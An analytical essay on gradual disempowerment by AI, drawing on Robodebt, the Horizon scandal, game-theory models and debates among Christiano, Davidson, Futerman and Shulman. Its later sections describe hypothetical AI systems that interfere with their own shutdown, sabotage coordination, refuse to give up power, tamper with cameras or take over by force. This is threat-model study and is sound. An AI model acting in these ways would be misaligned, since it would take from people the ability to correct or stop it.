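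The stories are fiction, so they show at most that the process is coherent. They also assume a lot of ability. The automated companies negotiate more creatively than other companies, and their software can upgrade itself. In the fastest version, one automated organisation sets up anonymous news sites and leaks true information about companies, which makes those companies more willing to do business with automated organisations. Other organisations notice the pattern within weeks and open their own news sites. They need much less ingenuity to copy the idea than the first organisation needed to come up with it.

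### Does variation smuggle in invention?

Selection works only on responses that already exist. It may therefore seem that improvisation is still required, though only from the few firms that first tried something new and not from the many that survive.

Institutions can often respond to a new problem without anyone improvising. An insurer may have a 1995 rule about engines in leisure boats that happens to suit roof batteries, and may apply it without realising that batteries are a new problem. In other cases, people invent the response well in advance. The engineers who wrote the management software in Critch's story could have spent years designing it, which would not be improvisation. Machine learning can also produce new behaviour by making many small changes to a system and keeping those that raise its score.

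However, accident and small changes can't always produce a response. Suppose that coping with a major cyberattack takes five things, such as spare equipment and staff who know how to work without computers, and that each is found in one firm in ten. If the five are independent, one firm in 100,000 has them all, and the chance of finding such a firm among 500 is about half a per cent. If each thing is useful by itself, firms can add them one at a time, and before long some will have all five. But if the five only work together, a firm with four does no better than a firm with none, so the industry will probably not acquire the full set unless somebody designs the whole response.

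Variation therefore sometimes requires invention, but selection greatly reduces how much is needed. One firm in 500 can invent something without time pressure, and the others can copy it. The inventor can also be a person. An engineer who finds a way to run a warehouse with fewer people adds variation to a process that may eventually reduce her own influence, whether or not she wants that result. As long as people keep supplying such ideas, automation can spread without AI systems improvising. If people stop, further progress on problems like the cyberattack would require AI systems that can design a response, though not necessarily during the attack.

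### How strong is the pressure to compete?

All of this assumes that competitors can't agree to stop, which Davidson doubts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. A few companies and a few countries, mainly the United States and China, lead in AI, so perhaps dozens of people control them. He asks why those people would compete so hard that they lost their own power, especially if truthful AI advisers could warn them. Governments can regulate companies, and AI could help rivals reach agreements. He wants the pressure to "compete viciously" weighed against people's self-interest in keeping control.

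In the market example, firms that keep people in charge lose half their market within a working lifetime if doing so reduces their relative growth by 10 per cent a year. If the reduction is 1 per cent, the same loss takes about three centuries, which leaves plenty of time to pass a law.

Davidson thinks the rivalry is probably an iterated prisoner's dilemma. In this repeated game, each side gains for a while by racing ahead alone, but both do better if both hold back. Say two states each get 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 5 for one year, after which its rival races too, for good. If *d* is the value of next year's payoff relative to this year's, holding back is at least as good when

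3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ 0.5.

So leaders can keep the agreement if they care at least half as much about next year as about this one. If the rival takes two years to notice cheating, *d* has to be at least 0.71. If racing first gives a permanent lead that yields 5 every year, no value of *d* is high enough. Coordination is therefore easiest when each side can inspect the other and an early lead soon fades, neither of which is certain for advanced AI.

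Davidson also makes the strongest opposing case he can. He imagines about 20 frontier developers, several geopolitical blocs and hundreds of companies that adapt AI products for particular markets. The AI systems partly pursue their own aims, though they don't seek power, and firms that use them anyway gain a large advantage. People adopt ideologies that justify what they are doing, and come to prefer AI systems that flatter them to ones that warn them. Those who still want the truth start fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth shrinks. Agreements fail because neither country will let the other's AI inspect its own. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that divert more than 99 per cent of the value they produce to their own aims.

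This case has the variety and the many competitors that selection needs, unlike a contest between two governments. Davidson finds it coherent but doubts that changes this large would happen. He notes that cultures often change because older generations die, and he doesn't expect that to continue. One reply is that older people usually lose influence long before they die, as they leave work and lose touch. Davidson thinks there are coherent ways for everyone to lose power even if developers can make AI do what people want, but he guesses that they are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

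A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replies that leaders may knowingly accept bad long-term deals, such as a hundred years of wealth and power followed by an AI takeover of their domain. Once some do, others have to follow, because someone without power in the short term won't be around to use it in the long term. There is also no obviously correct way for the parties to divide the gains from cooperation. The co-author's main objection is that safer AI may perform much worse, so competitors might not use it even if developers know how to build it. Another commenter agrees that truthful advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asks why today's leaders so often appoint bad ones.

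David Duvenaud, another co-author, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that competitive pressure would constrain any party that came to power, whatever it had promised voters. He thinks similar pressure once helped ordinary people, because countries that schooled them and gave them a say in politics became richer and stronger in war than others, and so democracy spread. If AI does the work and the fighting, the same competition could favour governments that restrict their citizens. The history is open to dispute, since people also had to fight for the vote. If Duvenaud is right, competition among a few dozen states can change how governments treat people, but the change took two or three centuries.

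Much of the disagreement depends on how much an organisation loses by keeping people in control, which researchers could start measuring now. They could compare the costs and growth, over several years, of similar firms that differ in how many AI decisions a person checks properly. A difference of a fraction of a percentage point would favour Davidson's view that the pressure is weak, at least in that industry. If the difference were 10 percentage points, firms would have little time to agree on a common rule before the most careful of them lost most of their business.

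## How institutions answer opposition with ordinary means

Christiano expects the combined effect of many AI systems to work against attempts to repair the process, and a common rule that protects human oversight would be one such attempt. This opposition may not need much ingenuity, because in *What failure looks like* he also writes that, in the short term, the forces taking control from people look much like corporate lobbying against the public interest, which companies have practised for generations.

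Kulveit and colleagues also compare the process to lobbying, citing the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. They expect companies that profit from replacing people with AI to do the same. Some of the tobacco companies' methods were new in the 1950s, such as paying for research that made the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled. But the companies had years to develop these methods, and other industries have since copied them.

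### The usual answers

| Opposition | Usual answers |
| --- | --- |
| Complaint | A standard letter, an internal review, a long wait |
| Lawsuit | Settling with whoever sued, appealing, outspending the other side |
| Strike or boycott | Replacement workers, stockpiles, a small concession, relocation |
| Regulation | Lobbying, publicity, a court challenge, minimal compliance, relocation |
| Election | Donations, publicity, promises, waiting for the next government |

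An institution can use most of these answers without understanding why people object. It can send the same letter to someone with a trivial grievance and to someone who has found a fatal flaw. Choosing among known answers is a familiar skill, even when the complaint is new.

AI could also make it unnecessary for institutions to respond to some opposition. An employer whose machines keep working through a strike, for example, doesn't have to respond to it. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage when employers can use AI workers, and boycotts to weaken as consumers' share of resources shrinks.

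### Robodebt

In July 2015 the Australian government began using an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The system used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. It took a person's income from tax records, averaged it across fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported each fortnight. The person then had to explain any discrepancy. If she didn't, the government decided she owed a debt, which it could recover from later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

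Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the full year, so the system would record A$500 of unreported income for every fortnight she was on benefits. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) wrote that this flaw should have been obvious to senior officials and the responsible minister, because many welfare recipients have casual or intermittent work. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

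The first objections came from inside the government. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes a royal commission's account of how officials dealt with them. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. A paper for ministers in February 2015 still mentioned the department's advice that the law would have to change. By 3 March, a draft for the Cabinet process left out averaging and said that no legislation was necessary. It also falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

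The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but it continued until November 2019. In the meantime, the government answered the criticism in several of the ways listed in the table.

The commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services from February 2016, had used information about welfare recipients in the media to distract from the scheme's problems and discourage criticism, which it called an abuse of power. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* records a later minister reading out the commission's description of the strategy as "a form of counter-attack" that singled out people who had complained.

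The government also continued the scheme despite losing cases. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed officials' decisions, repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt. The commission later found that when the Ombudsman investigated, the Department of Social Services took part in a deception that influenced the resulting report.

When the Melbourne nurse Madeleine Masterton sued, the government received legal advice that she had good prospects of success. It recalculated her debt to zero. It had done the same 76 other times when people went to court, according to a government speaker in a partisan exchange reproduced in Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice*. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, described the official response to doubts about legality as "hunker down and wait to be sued", according to InDaily's *Robodebt victims had ‘ice cube’s chance in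 hell’ with Centrelink* (2023).

In November 2019 the government conceded a test case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for another woman, Deanna Amato, and stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone. A class action began the same month. The government settled it for about A$112 million without admitting liability, and Murphy approved the settlement in 2021. He saw little evidence at the time that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

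The Labor Party promised a royal commission if it won the 2022 election, and it kept the promise, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. By its own summary, the commission obtained over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. It made public many documents that the victims' lawyers had never seen, and two members of the class action used them to challenge the earlier settlement. In June 2026 Beach approved a further payment of up to A$548.5 million. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of that as compensation, as Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Beach expects the last payments by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

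Holmes found at least three suicides that appeared to result from the scheme, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, The New Daily (2026) reports, so defending it turned out badly even financially. But most of that cost came years after the decisions to defend it.

### Horizon

A similar dispute at the British Post Office lasted much longer. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran most of the branches as self-employed contractors, had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. Faults in Horizon made it show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded the money, ended contracts, and prosecuted people for theft and false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, about 700 of them in cases the Post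 Office itself had brought.

The helpline told many subpostmasters who phoned that nobody else had the problem. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven of them, and Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales, helped found a campaign group. After pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012, but it ended their contract in 2015 after they had criticised both the system and the Post Office's investigations. In 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke warned the Post Office that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about known faults, and the Post Office did not tell the people it had convicted.

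Bates and 554 others then sued. Halfway through the litigation, after losing an important judgment, the Post Office asked the judge, Peter Fraser, to step down for apparent bias. He refused. In December 2019 the Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left the claimants only about £12 million, little more than £20,000 each. A few days later Fraser ruled that Horizon had contained serious faults and called the Post Office's denials "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat".

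The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021. Most of the others stood until a television drama in January 2024 caused such an outcry that Parliament overturned convictions by law that May. In July 2025 the public inquiry under Wyn Williams reported that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation, and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

In both cases officials, ministers, lawyers and press officers defended the automated system's figures with methods they already knew, some legitimate and some not. The system kept producing figures but did nothing to protect itself. If anything, the opponents needed more ingenuity, because scattered individuals had to find one another, pay for lawyers and prove faults in systems they couldn't inspect. But they had years to do this, so they improvised little either.

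People outside the institutions eventually forced them to stop. Courts and inquiries could demand documents without depending on the institution's goodwill, but being an outside body was not enough. Crikey's *Cut Through podcast transcript 20 March 2026* (2026) lists six investigations into Robodebt, including one by the Ombudsman and two by the Senate. The speaker in Parliament said the Senate inquiries couldn't get the legal advice in the Masterton case, which came to light only through the royal commission.

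### Why losing one case at a time can pay

Suppose an institution wrongly claims an amount *D* from each of many people. A fraction *q* of them sue. In each of those cases, the institution drops the claim and also pays legal costs of *c*. Everyone else pays up. The institution still comes out ahead if

*q* < *D* / (*D* + *c*).

If *D* is A$4,000, about the average Robodebt claim, and *c* is A$20,000, the scheme makes money as long as fewer than one person in six sues. Far fewer will, because hiring a lawyer costs more than the debt. If the speaker's figure is right and the 77 debts were of average size, cancelling them cost the government about A$310,000, less than 0.02 per cent of what it had claimed. An official or an AI system could keep up this policy with a single rule to cancel the debt of anyone who sues.

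An institution that gives in to individuals avoids a ruling that others could use. Class actions, test cases and published judgments therefore threaten it more than the same number of private victories, because one decision can cover everyone. Several of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would make it harder for agencies to lose cases unnoticed. The commission wanted the tribunal's successor to publish important first-instance decisions on social security, and the departments to tell senior officials about significant rulings. It also asked the government to consider a body that could audit automated decisions, and to open the underlying rules and algorithms to independent experts.

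### Opposition to AI itself

People already use these forms of opposition against AI. In the United States, much of the local resistance is to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Residents object to their noise, their water use and their effect on electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a research project run by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted projects worth US$64 billion that had been blocked or delayed amid local opposition by March 2025. It counted another US$98 billion from late March to June. These sums are the announced value of whole projects, and a delayed project may still go ahead, so the totals overstate what opponents prevented.

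In August 2025, for example, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site for a large data centre. Annexation would have given the data centre access to city water. The developer continued the project on the same site, outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needed far less water.

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although parts of the industry had supported the ban. That December, President Trump pursued much the same end by ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

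Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it had raised US$125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' observation that AI companies have a financial reason to resist some regulation. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave US$20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Competing companies can therefore fund opposition to deregulation as well as lobbying for it.

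### Which answers AI can perform

AI systems are already good at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 study in *Science* also led by Kobi Hackenburg, helps explain where such an advantage could come from. Almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. Training the models for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing their instructions by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made less difference. In one training method, a second model learned to predict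 which of several possible replies would persuade best, and the chatbot sent that reply. This is the trial and error that Christiano described, and it requires no understanding of why the listener objects. The most persuasive models also tended to make more inaccurate claims.

Persuading people is easier in an experiment than in a real campaign, though. The participants had agreed to take part, whereas a company first has to get people's attention. Its opponents will also argue back, perhaps with the same AI. And a change of opinion during one conversation may not last until an election, or make a minister change a law.

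Some lobbying has needed even less skill, and no advanced AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for 8.5 million of them. On the other side, a 19-year-old student used simple software to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names.

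Some legal work is just as repetitive. In *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020), the Pew Charitable Trusts found that American courts had decided more than 70 per cent of debt collection lawsuits by default in the previous decade, usually because the person being sued hadn't responded. The collector only had to file a standard claim. AI can write these claims and the letters that come before them, but it can make serious mistakes. Since 2023, judges have punished lawyers for submitting AI-written documents that cited invented cases. Mistakes are most likely to be caught when a judge or opposing lawyer looks for them, and a letter to someone who can't afford a lawyer may get no such check.

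Some of a defending institution's work relies on particular people. A lobbyist's value often depends on whom she knows, and a company may need an experienced lawyer to decide whether to settle a case that threatens its whole business. But the institution could leave this work to a few people and use AI for the thousands of letters, comments and claims.

### What changes when both sides delegate

Cheap AI lawyers could help the victims more than the institution. Murphy described a "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between the Commonwealth and the people from whom it demanded money. An AI system that explains a debt letter and drafts an appeal would reduce the gaps in resources and capacity. It could also reduce the gap in information by reading the institution's files once a court had forced their release. At two minutes per document, one person working full-time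 would need about 20 years to read the royal commission's 958,000 documents. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that many problems of overseeing an automated state might disappear if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests.

However, AI also makes defence cheaper. In the example above, if AI cuts the institution's cost per case from A$20,000 to A$500, its break-even point rises from 17 to 89 per cent. The share of people who sue would have to rise more than fivefold to offset this.

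If nearly everyone did appeal, the tribunal would become the bottleneck. A tribunal that could decide 20,000 cases a year would need more than 21 years to decide 433,000 appeals. Such a delay helps whichever side holds the money in the meantime. The royal commission recommended that Services Australia not recover a debt while the person was disputing it, unless the law expressly allowed recovery. Under that rule, the delay would hurt the agency instead. The balance of power between two automated sides may therefore depend more on such rules than on which side has the better AI.

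The tribunal would also have a strong reason to delegate its own work. AI could then send the demand, write the appeal, answer it and draft the ruling, while a person approves rulings in bulk. Robodebt and Horizon ended because outsiders examined what the institutions were doing. An AI tribunal could do this well if it were independent and somebody checked its decisions. But if the agency and the tribunal used the same model, they might miss the same errors.

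In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud expects people who no longer have jobs to spend more time on political activism, with AI to help them. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population had that much time, he thinks, the state could not tolerate the protests it tolerates today and would restrict them. Wiblin pointed out a tension in this view, since people would lose their political freedom by becoming such effective activists. Restricting protest is another familiar response to opposition, although governments have so far needed people to enforce the restrictions.

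Duvenaud doesn't expect elections to solve the problem either, because he thinks competition will constrain any government. He expects frustrated voters to keep replacing politicians who promised human oversight with others who make the same promise. Robodebt gives some reason to doubt this, since a change of government led to the inquiry that exposed the scheme. But stopping Robodebt did not put Australia at a disadvantage against other countries, whereas slowing automation might.

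### Whether slow harm leaves enough time

Davidson asks why people can't respond to gradual disempowerment as its problems emerge. An AI takeover or AI-assisted coup may become apparent only when it is too late to stop, and whoever is behind it will resist strongly. Gradual disempowerment gives people time to see what is going wrong and use powerful AI to work out a response. In the extreme case where everyone is losing power, everyone will have a strong reason to act. He concludes that much of the work on this risk can wait.

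Robodebt and Horizon support him up to a point. Both ended without opponents needing a brilliant new strategy. But when opponents have more time, so does the institution, and in both cases correction came long after somebody had understood the problem. The royal commission thought that Robodebt's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017, nearly three years before the scheme ended. The Post Office kept fighting for six years after Clarke's warning.

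Delay also matters more when many institutions automate at once. If a country starts four harmful schemes a year and takes three years to stop each one, about 12 will be running at any time. Faster automation could increase the number of schemes started each year without reducing the time it takes to stop them.

These cases look more discouraging than they should, partly because the victims were mostly poor, isolated or already suspected of dishonesty. Ministers and judges might act much sooner if their own influence were at stake, as Davidson expects. They could also have far better advice than officials had in 2015. In Davidson's strongest case against his own view, people don't want that advice and ignore even rigorous studies showing that their AI misleads them.

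Other features make the cases look too encouraging. Robodebt was unlawful, so a court could rule against it. A company that replaces its managers with AI, or a ministry that lets AI draft its policies, may break no law. Opponents would then have to change the law in the face of lobbying, publicity and threats to relocate. Robodebt was also easy to stop, because the government only had to stop sending the letters. But if an agency no longer employs anyone who can decide claims, a court order to switch off its AI would also stop the payments.

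Davidson's argument therefore works best for harms that are visible, unlawful and easy to reverse. For other harms, waiting is risky even if the process is slow, because correcting them depends on things that must already be in place, such as independent tribunals, access to documents and staff who can still do the work. Institutions can weaken all of these through budget cuts, secrecy and layoffs, which are also familiar measures.

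## When opposition would force a new kind of response

The victims of Robodebt and Horizon complained, sued and lobbied politicians. People who wanted to reverse delegation to AI could also order AI systems to stop and, if that failed, cut the power or take up arms. As opposition escalates, the usual responses to it might stop working, and an AI system might have to work out a new one.

One way to look for that point is to assume that AI systems never resist. Gideon Futerman, posting as GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, calls a system shutdownable if it shuts down when asked and doesn't try to prevent this. Suppose that all AI systems are shutdownable and otherwise do only the work people assign to them. If delegation survives some form of opposition under these conditions, no AI system had to improvise a defence. In rising order of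 severity, opposition could take five forms:

1. Individuals stop using AI.
2. A principal, meaning a person or body with authority over an AI system, shuts that system down.
3. A country withdraws authority from many systems.
4. Several countries do so together.
5. People use force.

Timing matters too, because an institution that has months to respond can retrain its systems, while one that has hours cannot.

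### Refusals and single shutdowns

Individuals who stop using AI rarely force anyone to respond. Suppose a bank earns $100 a year from each customer and spends $80 serving them. If AI cuts that cost to $72, the bank's profit per customer rises from $20 to $28, so it makes more in total unless more than about 29 per cent of its customers leave because of the change. It can also watch the departures for several quarters before deciding whether to bring back some staff.

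A shutdown by a principal is more abrupt. A hospital that shuts down an AI system because it keeps double-booking operating theatres still needs a timetable for Monday. If it no longer employs schedulers, it will probably go back to an older version or rent a rival product, so delegation continues with a different system. The hospital can choose which AI it uses but has much less control over whether it uses one. Somebody may have to improvise a timetable over the weekend, but a nurse can do that with a spreadsheet.

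Futerman argues that if competition is strong enough, organisations that ever shut down their AI may lose out to those that never do. This is too strong for most businesses, because a firm that stops its systems for two weeks once in ten years loses about 0.4 per cent of a decade's output, which most firms would survive. The argument works better for air defence, where a gap of an hour could be fatal. It also works where owners use the shutdown to make the organisation serve people better in a way that leaves it permanently less competitive. Such owners might keep a veto but be unable to use it without losing to rivals.

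### When a country takes back authority

The benefits agency described earlier decides 100,000 cases a year, and after the handover its officials work 10,500 hours a year. Suppose Parliament orders officials to decide every case themselves, without AI drafts. If a routine case takes half an hour and an unusual one takes an hour, the agency needs 55,000 hours. Its six or seven officials can do less than a fifth of the work, so it has to find about 28 more.

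If the order takes effect in three months, most claimants will wait a long time for their money, and Parliament will come under pressure to grant an exemption. If it takes effect in three years and comes with a budget for hiring and training, the agency can probably comply. The AI system does nothing except stop in both cases. The first order fails because the agency has lost the staff to carry it out.

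Futerman describes the same problem for a whole civilisation. People may come to depend so heavily on automated organisations that shutting them down would be catastrophic, and the old ways of working may no longer cope with a more complex world. Businesses that profit from the arrangement lobby to protect it. He adds that they may at first oppose a shutdown because it would cost them money and later oppose it on principle, even when continuing does far more harm than stopping would.

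A government that retreats from its own order rarely has to do so within hours. Parliaments debate for months, which gives companies time for familiar responses such as lobbying and lawsuits. An emergency order that takes effect overnight would leave no time to retrain AI systems, but systems that obey the order don't need to improvise.

If a country can still do the work without AI, people get their authority back. Rivals that keep their AI systems may then overtake it economically and militarily, as Christiano expects, but that can also happen without any AI resisting.

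In a comment on Futerman's post, David Manheim questions whether people have this kind of control even now. He writes that legal protections prevent a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy from reliably getting a particular company to turn off a data centre, and that even a supermajority couldn't do it quickly. He thinks critics could fairly say that companies already ignore laws and that a few people already hold most of the power, for reasons that have had little to do with AI. David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, disagrees about the last few years but is inclined to see the process as a continuation of older trends. If so, failure to shut down AI wouldn't by itself show that people had lost any control. It would be better to compare what a determined majority can achieve over five years now with what it could achieve over the same period after delegation.

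### When several countries act together

An agreement among all the countries that can run large AI systems would remove the threat of falling behind. If these countries had also kept enough staff to do the essential work, obedient systems would stop and delegation would end. Delegation would continue only if the agreement failed or someone resisted it.

Agreements can fail easily. Suppose a pact needs ten countries, and each has a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten remain is 60 per cent after one year and about 8 per cent after five. In reality the chances aren't independent, since one departure may encourage others, and members can punish a country that leaves.

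Futerman says the problem can be seen as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each principal would like the others to shut down their AI first, so that its own automated organisation can outcompete theirs before it also shuts down. Davidson's repeated version of the game gives more reason for hope, unless a lead gained during the others' shutdown is permanent. Futerman also expects AI systems to do much of the negotiating. How readily they accept risks or compromises may depend on how developers first trained them, so even obedient negotiators could make agreement less likely.

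Countries usually take years to negotiate a treaty, so companies and governments that oppose it have time to respond, but they would have no warning of a secret agreement to cut power to data centres on the same night. To defeat such a plan, an AI system would have to notice what was happening and respond within minutes or hours, probably to a situation that had never occurred before. This is the clearest case in which delegation could continue only if an AI system improvised, unless people who opposed the shutdown improvised instead, which they might.

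### Eight pathways with AI that can be shut down

Futerman asks how disempowerment could become permanent even if developers knew how to make AI that can be shut down. He defines permanent disempowerment as humanity no longer being able to meaningfully influence the state and direction of civilisation. His post, which summarises an early draft, sets out eight pathways, seven of which seem to require no resistance from AI.

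| Pathway | How people lose influence | Must AI resist anyone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power passes to a few principals | Only people who can switch off automated organisations still matter, or a dictator no longer needs the public | Not its principals, but perhaps the public |
| Principals hand over power | They think that shutting AI down is wrong, or fear that someone else will do it | Not at first |
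| Misaligned AI seeks power | AI systems break the rules and take over | Yes |
| The law protects AI | AI gains a right not to be shut down, or political and property rights | Not while people obey the law |
| AI-driven culture changes values | People or AI systems come to favour disempowerment | In one version |
| Shutdown costs too much | Nobody dares to use the off switch | No |
| Using a veto is uncompetitive | Organisations that shut down their AI lose out | No |
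| Countries and firms can't coordinate | Everyone waits for the others | No |

The count of seven is right if resistance means disobeying a principal's shutdown order to start the process. It looks less secure when we consider what happens if people later want their power back. Suppose principals remove the off switch because they believe AI systems have moral rights, and their grandchildren disagree. The grandchildren will fail to regain power only if the AI systems refuse to give it up, or if shutdown has become too costly, uncompetitive or hard to coordinate. The same applies to legal protection. Futerman accepts that people can change a law, but says that by then nobody may be able to switch the systems off.

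One version of cultural change also involves resistance. AI systems might update their own goals as they learn from an AI-dominated culture, and decide to prevent shutdown. In the other versions, AI advisers persuade their principals, or the new values lead to legal protection.

The pathway in which a few principals hold power fits awkwardly with Futerman's definition, because a dictator who can switch off his AI systems still influences civilisation. Humanity loses its influence only if he or his successors later hand power to AI systems, for instance by naming one as heir.

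That leaves three pathways that need no AI resistance at any stage: high costs, uncompetitive vetoes and failed coordination. Futerman says AI sabotage could play a part in two of them. Where shutdown costs too much, a minority of self-preserving or misaligned AI systems might exaggerate its risks or undermine efforts to make it safer. Where coordination is the problem, misaligned systems might sabotage talks. He says people with an interest in the status quo could do the same in both cases, and lobbyists have cast doubt on inconvenient evidence for decades. Sabotage therefore makes these pathways more likely to succeed, but they don't require AI to improvise.

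Resistance to shutdown can begin without a plan. Futerman notes that a system indifferent to shutdown may interfere with it by accident while pursuing something else. Suppose 1,000 AI systems manage office networks, and ten of them close idle connections to save money, including the connection to their off switch. When the owner tries to shut down all 1,000, these ten keep running, and an engineer copies their settings to other systems because they have been reliable. After several rounds of this, most systems could be hard to shut down even though none had ever tried to avoid it. This can happen only if nobody checks the off switches, and an owner could check them every month.

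### Whom automated forces obey

When people use force, the outcome depends on whom the police and army obey. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways human security forces restrain a government. If a government harms the groups from which it recruits soldiers, those soldiers may stage a coup or stand aside while others overthrow it. Police and soldiers can also refuse particular orders. AI could weaken both restraints, and better surveillance could let a state stop unrest before it puts pressure on the government. People would then lose revolution as a last resort.

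An automated police force that breaks up a protest on a minister's orders is doing its assigned work, and would stop if the minister told it to. Its complete obedience to the people it answers to therefore does not protect everyone else, and can even make a revolt fail.

Security forces already have plans for much of the work of suppressing a revolt, including curfews, roadblocks, mass arrests and cutting off communications. In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters organised through messaging apps, moved on before the police could surround them and pointed lasers at cameras. Although the protesters were more inventive, the authorities suppressed the movement with tear gas, thousands of arrests and, in 2020, a new national security law, helped by pandemic restrictions on gatherings.

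Governments have often fallen because their soldiers refused to act. In Petrograd in February 1917, soldiers fired on crowds one day and began to mutiny the next. Within days most of the garrison had joined the revolution, and the tsar abdicated. Machines that fired when ordered would have removed the risk of mutiny without having to devise any new tactic.

Large numbers can also make up for a lack of ingenuity. The engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled battles in which each side's losses are proportional to the number of opponents firing at it. If *A* automated units each have effectiveness *a*, and *B* rebels each have effectiveness *b*, the two sides are evenly matched when

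*aA*² = *bB*².

If clever tactics make each rebel nine times as effective as an automated unit, the government needs only three units per rebel to fight to a draw. The model assumes that both sides can see and aim at each other, so it understates the advantage of rebels who hide among civilians. Surveillance matters partly because it makes hiding harder.

The familiar methods still leave gaps, because opponents look for situations that the security forces haven't prepared for. Saboteurs, unlike storms, choose the weakest part of an electricity grid. Opponents can also change tactics within a day, much faster than a developer could retrain the AI systems. A government with experienced commanders can let them handle surprises and use AI for patrols and arrests. If it has replaced the commanders too, its AI systems have to improvise or rely on outnumbering the opponents.

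If governments everywhere took this route, most people would lose their influence, as Davidson fears, but power would be concentrated in the commanders and ministers who remained in charge. Everyone would lose power only if the people who command the machines also lost control of them.

### Shulman's objection and the ignored order

The researcher Carl Shulman thinks Christiano's story ends with this loss of control. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, he writes that Christiano's phrasing misleads readers into thinking that no robot armies seize power in the story, and he cites a *Vox* article about the essay as an example of the misunderstanding. He argues that by that stage in the story every army worth anything would be robotic, and that AI systems that came into conflict with people would have military force that people couldn't overcome, even if they were united.

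If Shulman is right, competence at familiar tasks is enough only for the start of the whimper scenario. An army that could defeat all of humanity while people desperately searched for its weaknesses would almost certainly be able to improvise.

Christiano agreed that robot armies are important in Part II, but didn't see them as a short-term concern in Part I. There, people have built AI systems that avoid obvious harm, for example by choosing actions that lead to videos people would rate as acceptable. When things go wrong, the videos still look fine, because the problem is too complicated for people to see. Shulman replied that Christiano himself had described how such a system might tamper with the camera. Christiano thought people would probably avoid failures that blatant for a long time, even in worlds where they eventually failed.

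He also thought failure would come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to fail than losing such a war. In his view, talking about that kind of war makes human unity look like a solution when it only buys time.

The two disagree more about how long a partial loss of control could last. Shulman considers it unstable because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to do this would soon lose almost everything. He could imagine AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's robot army stays under human control. Christiano expected the period described in Part I to look brief to an onlooker, with a robot takeover perhaps about a year later, mostly because AI progress would be so fast by then.

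Shulman's argument assumes that people who can reverse the damage will do so, but in the pathways based on high costs and failed coordination, they don't. A country could have a working off switch for decades without using it because each government decides to wait. But if progress is as fast as Christiano expects, AI systems able to win by force will exist soon after gradual disempowerment begins, whether or not disempowerment depends on them.

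Christiano did stand by one description in *What failure looks like* of how control might end, in which military leaders "might issue an order and find it is ignored". They panic and respond strongly, but the response may run into the same problem. This description comes from Part II, where influence-seeking systems fill the army, police and civil service, so it doesn't apply to the whimper scenario.

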